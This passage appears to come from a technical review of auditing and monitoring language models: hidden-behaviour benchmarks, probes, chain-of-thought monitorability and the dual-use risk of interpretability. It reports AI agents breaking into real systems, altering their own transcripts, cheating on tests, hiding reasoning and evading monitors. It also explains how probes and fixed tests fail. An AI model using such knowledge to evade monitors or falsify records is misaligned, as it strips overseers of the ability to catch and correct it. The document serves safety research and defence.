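Some positions give very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. If three positions give 0.9, 1.1 and 13 for the same entry, the average is 5, although two of the three values are near 1. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each and learns a weight for each table. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.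 They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings from a lab meeting.

The lens applies a fixed multiplication, so its output can't contain an invented story, as the verbaliser's can. But the lens gives only a list of words. If the list includes "test" and "fake", the auditor has to decide whether the model has classified the prompt as a possible evaluation or the prompt is just about counterfeit exam papers.

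### Internal tools compared with questioning

Testing on one model with one planted motive is a narrow basis for choosing tools. AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, one gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and another cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers.

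The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations, and in others by training on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalises confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two kinds of training and two levels of resistance.

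The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
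| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent all the results. The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, helped only with the easiest models. These were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, and the tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models with the same protection that were trained on conversations. On models with the stronger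 protection, agents did between three and four percentage points worse with the internal tools than without them.

Part of the black-box tools' lead may come from the way the researchers built the models. Prompting the models to continue plain text worked in more than 80% of audits of those trained on documents, probably because it led them to produce more text like those documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

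The benchmark also predates natural language autoencoders. The most similar tool it included was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about an activation. The oracle was one of the two best tools for reading internal states, and it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The two studies also measure different things. AuditBench tests whether an auditor can find out what a model does, which is often possible by talking to it. In the game with the fictitious Oxford study, the auditor had to find out why the model behaved as it did, and several causes could have led it to put the same chocolate in the same recipe. Black-box questioning doesn't always work, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and simple internal methods were not reliable either.

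### A good tool in the wrong hands

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Agents that were able to make the model continue plain text did not try it in two-thirds of their runs. The helper models raised the success rate so much because they did work that the agents had neglected.

A tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas in the summaries. This helped with some behaviours. They found the model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 audits, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering models towards honesty was worse,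 because it often made them admit to faults they did not have.

The agent also has to interpret the evidence. For the model that cheats on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. For the model that becomes sceptical when it discusses specific AI regulations, the features led agents to the right subject, and in one group of models the success rate rose from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16. Agents succeeded in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

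Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent may use the same tools better. The researchers expect that the need for helper models may shrink. But their results are a reason not to judge a tool for reading internal states only by whether its output contains the answer.

### Investigating the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and need to find out why. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic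 at first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment. The investigators examined what the model wrote, asked it follow-up questions at different points in the transcript, replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence, and read its activations. To read the activations, they used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. They treated a concept as meaningfully supported when both tools pointed to it.

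The internal tools contributed fairly little to the conclusions. They "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state did. In another incident, they weakly suggested that an unreleased research model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task.

Replaying the incident and questioning the model gave clearer results. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and these copies identified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified it as real only about 1% of the time. In another experiment, the investigators made the evidence stronger just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real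 rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It always abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Internal tools might show whether the model sincerely believed in the simulation, but so far they have provided only a hint.

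The investigators still trusted the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. It also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that reads activations would not have to rely on the model's own account, although it could make other mistakes.

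Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### From investigations to monitors

These investigations were one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey announced on December 3, 2026 that it would now concentrate on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Another reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to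 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

Monitoring with a verbaliser is harder than auditing with one. An investigator can spend days on one transcript and check each suspicion by other means, while a monitor has to judge a constant stream of new transcripts. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, so a monitor has to choose which activations to read and may miss the important ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be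 a primary line of defence.

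## When internal signals and explanations mislead

Many of the detectors described so far scored almost perfectly in their developers' tests. A probe can score this well by detecting attacks, but also by detecting which dataset a prompt came from, its length or its position on a screen. Explanations can mislead in a similar way, as the activation verbaliser's invented details showed.

### Probes that recognise the dataset

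Developers usually test a probe on prompts from the same datasets as its training examples. Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this practice greatly overestimates how well the probe will do on unfamiliar prompts. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections, along with harmless questions and office emails.

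Most of these datasets contain only one kind of prompt. For example, the emails from the energy company Enron are all harmless, and the HarmBench prompts are all harmful requests. A probe can therefore do well by learning what an Enron email looks like. As a rough estimate from Fomin's figures, a classifier given only each prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time if it always predicted that dataset's more common label. The dataset is also easy to identify from activations. A linear classifier identified it correctly for 89% of prompts using raw activations and 97% using sparse autoencoder features.

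To remove this advantage, Fomin leaves one whole dataset out of training and tests the probe on it, then repeats this for every dataset. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the full collection, $D_i$ one dataset in it and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ the probe trained on all the others, the result for that dataset is

$$\text{score}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\ D_i\big)$$

The table compares this with the usual test, in which training and test prompts are different but come from the same datasets.

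| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop in the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 is more serious than it may look, because the probe goes from ranking a random attack below a random harmless prompt about once in 250 pairs to doing so about once in 11.

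Averages also hide large differences between datasets. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the Llama probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails, 43% of the HarmBench prompts and 99% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The choice of threshold may partly explain these differences, since the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets, but a defender has to choose one before seeing the new attacks.

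On five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, the probe's accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when it had not been trained on the dataset being tested, so datasets with only one kind of prompt do not explain the whole gap.

Fomin then looked for the features responsible. If $w_j$ is the weight that a classifier gives to sparse autoencoder feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $D_i$, the feature's retention is

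$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature's retention is its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out, divided by its weight with all the datasets included. A feature whose weight starts at 2.0 and never falls below 1.8 has a retention of 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, the retention is 0.03, and the feature was useful only because of that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices put the Llama figure anywhere between 14% and 56%.

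On Llama, deleting all 14 suspicious features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight in training, also failed, and the best of them gained 0.7 points. Removing the directions that best identify the datasets made accuracy slightly worse on average. A HarmBench prompt is recognisable partly because it asks for something harmful, so a method that erases the signs of HarmBench will also erase some signs of harm.

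Despite these weaknesses, probes can catch some attacks better than a text-based filter. The Llama probe, set to a strict threshold and tested only on datasets left out of its training, caught 53% of injections hidden in external content and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard, which reads only text, caught 27% and flagged 3.0%. Llama Guard did much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% against the probe's 65%.

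### Length, position and layout

Even within one dataset, attacks may differ from harmless cases in ways unrelated to the threat. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks and added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each. A linear probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

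The researchers then changed only the banner's content, keeping the screenshot and the banner's position, font and colour the same. They did not retrain the probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish with the same number of characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
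| Coloured rectangle with no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe was evidently detecting that the screenshot had a text banner. It may also have responded a little to the text's meaning, because it scored the malicious instruction above the harmless one in 90% of the matched pairs. However, the researchers used only five different harmless instructions, and with only 20 test cases, the true value behind the 0.489 could plausibly lie between 0.33 and 0.65.

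The same study planted attacks in the text that the agent reads, either in the page description or in a tool's result. The probes scored 0.705 on page descriptions and 0.771 on tool results. A classifier with no access to the model scored 1.000 using four numbers: the current step, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. That perfect score is largely an artefact, because only attacked prompts were ever longer than their clean versions, and a real defender has no clean version to compare. In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues added harmless text of roughly the same length as the attack. The probes scored the harmless text above the attack in 70% of cases for page descriptions and 85% for tool results, which is worse than guessing.

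As a control, one study trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels. The probe fitted them perfectly but scored only 0.492 on new tasks with the correct labels. With more than 107,000 numbers per step and only 48 training tasks, a probe can fit almost anything, so its accuracy on its training data means nothing. The study recommends reporting such controls alongside any headline score. It covers one small model and presents its wider lesson as a conjecture.

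Gupta and Tembey discuss both Fomin's work and this study in their comparison of five injection detectors. They put their harmless prompts in the same template as the attacks, and the best overall AUROC was 0.84 on Qwen and 0.94 on Gemma. These scores are lower than in most of the original papers, though the harder attacks and the changes they made to the methods probably contributed as well.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

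A person reviewing a probe's alarm may want to know what set it off. The obvious answer is to list the features that added most to the score, where feature $j$ contributes its strength $z_j$ times its weight $w_j$. Such a list can describe the probe accurately and still mislead the reviewer if the probe relied on a shortcut. Fomin suggests multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention:

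$$\text{influence}_j = z_j \cdot w_j \cdot r_j$$

This changed the top 20 features for 98% of the prompts he tested. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more useful.

Explanations of the model itself need a stricter test. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output, and how convincing an explanation sounds is no measure of it. For explanations that pick out words in the input, researchers often use two scores called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for input $x$, and $r$ stands for the words that the explanation names, then

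$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those words. Suppose a model refuses a request with a probability of 0.90. Without the named words the probability is 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only the named words it is 0.85, and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and close to zero on sufficiency. A low comprehensiveness score is harder to interpret. The explanation may have named the wrong words, or the prompt may repeat the same information elsewhere.

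Deleting words also leaves broken text, and a model may respond to that rather than to the missing words. Steering, the equivalent test for internal explanations, has the same problem. Any large enough change will disturb the model, so the effect of steering must be compared with that of a random change of the same size. Another test replaces the model's weights with random ones. If an explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Some early attribution methods failed this test.

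An explanation can pass these tests and still be incomplete. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders do not account for 20% to 40% of the variation in Claude's activations, which may include what an auditor is looking for. Explanations can also miss how features work together. Fomin cites 2026 research by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen in which examining features one at a time led to wrong conclusions about causes because pairs of features interacted. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the whole field.

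A second method can expose an invented detail, but only if that method is likely to make different mistakes. Two verbalisers trained on summaries written by the same language model may well produce the same false detail.

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

Until about 2020, most criticism of explanation methods concerned unintended errors. Barez and colleagues recount the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Researchers then showed that a dishonest developer could choose what an explanation showed. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that were racially biased on real records but unbiased on the altered ones. The explanations mostly pointed to an irrelevant feature instead of race. That year, Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put very little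 attention on the words their predictions depended on, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Both demonstrations require control over the model's training, so they matter most to someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source or audits a company that has an incentive to pass. Someone who can only send prompts has far less influence over the explanation.

A language model may also change the evidence by behaving differently when it detects a test, much as Slack's classifiers did with altered records. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

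There is also some evidence that agents have tampered with their own transcripts. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, which relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their transcripts and had changed parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. 凤凰网科技 also covers attempts by OpenAI's agents to alter their records, but reports that METR found no evidence that any had successfully falsified their reasoning. The two reports may refer to different parts of the record.

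Asking a model afterwards what it did isn't reliable either. AISI found that models that had cheated in cybersecurity tests described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often presented it as permitted.

Developers can cause this kind of problem by accident. If training lowers a model's reward whenever its written reasoning looks suspicious, the model can learn to leave out the suspicious reasoning while behaving the same way. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this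 conclusion and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

### How far a monitor can rely on written reasoning

Written reasoning is just more output, but developers rely on it heavily, mainly because it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that a monitor can look for the intention to misbehave in a model's reasoning, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Henry quotes, says that its current reasoning monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

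AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December study, measures it by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

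A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of harmless cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but clears none of the harmless cases, so it scores zero.

Some of OpenAI's tests are interventions. For example, a tester might add a hint to a question, see that the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning reveals that the hint was the cause. But answers also vary by chance, and leaving out a hint that had no effect is not a failure of the reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published part of the test suite, along with a new way to filter out cases dominated by this random variation.

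Written reasoning can become less useful if a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, or if it gains more control over what it writes. As recently as March 2026, the second danger seemed remote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that included instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noticed that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

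By November, OpenAI's outlook had changed. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without text as their pretraining improves, and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. In the March study, however, reinforcement learning had reduced one small model's control more than tenfold, so the effect must depend on the kind of training. The November paper calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

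AISI's tests from December 2026 support this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only under explicit instructions and has no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to evade monitors that saw only their actions.

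The 40 minutes matter because a monitor can count on seeing a plan only if the model needs to write it down. A model probably still needs written reasoning to carry out a long attack on an unfamiliar network, but it can decide to skip a safety check without any. AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

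Developers may be able to reverse some of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information. If $C$ is the reasoning, $Y$ the output and $H$ the entropy, then

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or reject a payment. The entropy of its decision is 1 bit. If someone reading the model's reasoning could predict the decision with 90% confidence, the remaining entropy would be about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning would provide about 0.53 bits of information about the decision. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for hiding things from one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, including one trained against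 a monitor.

This is encouraging, but a reader can sometimes predict an answer from reasoning that played no part in producing it. A model that chose its answer before writing any reasoning, then wrote a consistent justification, would score well. The intervention tests with hints would be a good way to check whether the method makes reasoning more faithful or just more consistent.

### Why a fixed test is weak evidence of security

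Inputs designed against a known monitor can evade it, as researchers showed in 2025 for twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fomin notes that testing on a dataset left out of training does not measure this, and warns that a probe that scores similarly on his two tests may still fail against an attacker who sets out to beat it.

A fixed test measures an average. If a share $q_i$ of the test attacks is of type $i$, and the detector misses a fraction $m_i$ of that type, the test reports

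$$\bar m = \sum_i q_i\, m_i$$

An attacker who can find the weakest type faces a miss rate of $\max_i m_i$ instead. A test might contain 999 attacks of a kind that the detector misses 0.2% of the time and one of a kind that it misses 23% of the time. The reported miss rate would be 0.22%, which doesn't reveal the weak spot. These rates are realistic. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a retired monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in AISI's standard tests and up to 23% when the attacks were better prepared.

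Fixed tests can also be too easy in other ways. Gupta and Tembey cite one benchmark on which existing detectors did much worse when the attacks contained no explicit instructions. They cite another on which defences that had looked effective also blocked helpful instructions.

In an adaptive evaluation, skilled attackers know the defence and have time to improve their attacks, and evaluators measure how much effort a success took. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, takes this approach. AISI's testers found a way past every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. These times are upper bounds on the effort needed, since a better team might have been quicker.

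### Combining detectors, retraining and limiting attempts

Two detectors are better than one to the extent that they miss different attacks. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss the same attack with a probability of

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, a system that raises an alarm when either one fires will miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same attacks. The system's false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates, so a second detector with the same blind spots can make the system worse by adding false alarms without catching more attacks.

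Anthropic's probe and text classifier made different enough mistakes to be worth combining. Attention Tracker and PIShield look like another good pair, because one did best on successful injections and the other on failed ones. Gupta and Tembey scored each detector separately, so the benefit of combining them is unknown. The correlation between detectors' errors also comes from a fixed set of attacks. An attacker targeting both detectors will look for inputs that both miss, which raises the correlation.

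Retraining a detector repairs a weakness once the defender has seen it. In Fomin's results, the Llama probe caught 79% of attempts to make a model reveal a password when the dataset containing them was left out of training. It caught 99.5% when training included examples from that dataset, although this was measured on a different sample. Training a linear probe takes minutes, so a defender can respond quickly to each new kind of attack, but only after it has appeared. The defender should retrain the detector and avoid rewarding the model for evading it, for the same reason that developers try not to grade written reasoning.

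Limiting attempts makes the attacker's search slower. Suppose a service closes an account after three alarms, and every attempt that the detector catches raises one. If the detector misses a share $m$ of attempts, an account gets at least one attack past it with a probability of

$$1-(1-m)^3$$

With a miss rate of 0.2%, an attacker has a 0.6% chance of succeeding with each account and would need about 167 accounts on average. With a miss rate of 23%, the chance is 54%, and two accounts would usually be enough. Limits therefore make a strong detector much more useful but do little for a weak one. They also hurt legitimate users who set off repeated false alarms, and they have no effect on an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the model and the detector.

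## What published knowledge of a model's internals gives attackers and defenders

Attackers who learn from published research which internal signal a safeguard depends on also learn what to suppress or avoid. Barez and colleagues therefore call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use", and they class exploitation by attackers as an existing risk. The methods that correct a false belief in a model can also plant one, and steering can bring out harmful behaviour as easily as it suppresses it.

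How much an attacker gains from a paper depends mostly on whether they have the model's weights, and on what they could have done without the paper.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters depended on a single direction in activation space, so someone with the weights could disable refusal.

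Defenders learned from this that safety training had changed these models less than their behaviour suggested. It had added a thin layer of refusal but left the models able to answer harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around a model's capabilities, which further fine-tuning can quickly revive. The 2024 study also traced one kind of jailbreak to a weakening of the refusal signal, which gave developers a mechanism to look for as well as a list of bad prompts.

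A monitor that relies on the same internal signal as the model's refusals will tend to fail when they fail, so it adds little protection. A probe for harmful content should do better if the model represents harm and refusal separately.

All 13 models were open and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about how the strongest current models refuse.

### Attackers who have the weights

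The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes broad agreement that the risks of open models should be judged by "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The same test makes sense for publishing a research finding.

For someone who has a model's weights, the main alternative is fine-tuning. Developers have tried to make open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that reversed such protections with fewer than 100 training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models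 to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can probably download one.

The refusal finding therefore adds little for this kind of attacker, because the result is much the same as with fine-tuning. However, the 2024 paper describes its method as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, so more people could use it.

Knowledge of internals is more useful to an attacker who wants other people to use an altered model. That model has to behave normally and pass inspection, and crude fine-tuning may leave visible side effects. Barez and colleagues warn that as methods for editing a model's knowledge become more precise, they become more likely to enable undetected harmful changes. Such an attacker can also learn from published detectors what inspectors will look for. For example, Khilar's rule for finding a trigger in the weights fails against an attacker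 who knows the rule.

If fine-tuning is only a thin wrapper over a dangerous capability, developers can try to keep the model from acquiring that capability. O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering dangerous topics out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker has no hidden knowledge to revive and must teach the model the subject from the beginning. The November 2025 update cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse more robustly than other protections, though it describes the methods for open-weight models as immature.

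### Attackers behind an interface

An attacker who can only send prompts cannot edit a model's activations or weights. They also cannot compute a probe's score, because a probe such as the one Alfano and colleagues built for Beam works only with that model's activations. A paper about the model's internals can still suggest what a successful prompt would have to achieve. The attacker must then find such a prompt by trial and error, or practise on a different model and hope the result transfers.

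Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a target model is defended. They studied image classifiers, not language models. The attacker made small changes to an image to fool a substitute model, then submitted the image to the target. Only some targets had defences against such images, and the attacker had to choose between a defended and an undefended substitute. The researchers tested nine attacks across 181 models.

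Attacks worked better when the substitute matched the target. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the target lost with a matching substitute.

| Image collection | Target has no defence | Target has a defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 49.2 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 25.1 | 1.7 |

These figures are cautious. The first column compares undefended substitutes with the best defended one, and the second compares the worst defended substitute with undefended ones.

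Suppose that half of the targets have a defence and the attacker doesn't know which. On CIFAR-10, the attacker should probably assume that none has, because the opposite mistake costs far more. Learning the truth would then help only with the defended half, and the average gain would be

$$0.5 \times 4.6 = 2.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

or somewhat more with a better substitute. So secrecy about a defence can help, as Fenaux and colleagues conclude, but in this example it doesn't help much. Whether the same holds for language models is unknown. Fenaux and colleagues also note that Anthropic and OpenAI have championed openness about their defences, so an attacker often knows that a defence exists.

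### Whether interpretability favours the defender

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn argues that many interpretability tools help defenders more than attackers, using an analogy from biosecurity. Researchers who create a more dangerous virus to study defences against it are certain to create the danger but may never find a vaccine. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses carries no such risk, and Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like this. Its tools work on existing models, developers can use them before release, and ideas from one kind of network often carry over to another. Developers can also act on their findings immediately, for instance by switching off a dangerous model, whereas using them to build a more capable model takes further work.

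Hobbhahn weighs alignment against capabilities, not defenders against attackers, but some of the argument applies to security. A developer can use a general tool to examine many models for many faults, while an attacker has to do more work to turn it into an attack. But very little of that work may remain if a paper identifies the exact signal that a safeguard depends on. Hobbhahn allows for such cases, writing that a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon may give the defender almost no advantage, and suggests sharing risky results with a selected group.

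The two questions also lead to different judgements about which research is risky. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a discussion that Hobbhahn co-wrote, rates probing as fairly safe to publish because it seldom leads to better ways of building models, and rates fundamental insights into neural networks as riskier. For someone protecting a chatbot, the order is nearly reversed, because an attacker can use the details of a probe that guards a running service but has little use for a theory of how networks learn.

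*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that if researchers identify the circuits, or groups of connected components, behind a capability, an attacker could aim a prompt injection at that capability more precisely. It says the same understanding may also help build defences. At present, the report adds, only very expert people can do this analysis, and many studies cover only toy examples. These limits hinder both sides, but probably attackers more, since a company defending its own model usually has the weights and the specialists.

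Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold it in some cases. They also say that researchers who find a flaw in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before publishing. But they oppose restrictions on interpretability research as a whole, because openness lets other people check results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

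This advice is sensible, but researchers may not be able to tell which results are dangerous. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant argued that understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them improve it, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will favour one over the other. The same doubt applies to whether a result will help attackers or defenders more. Another participant quoted the argument that tools become good because thousands of people use them, complain and make small repairs, so keeping them private would leave defenders with worse tools. That argument is strong for software that many developers need, but weaker for the exact settings of one company's monitor.

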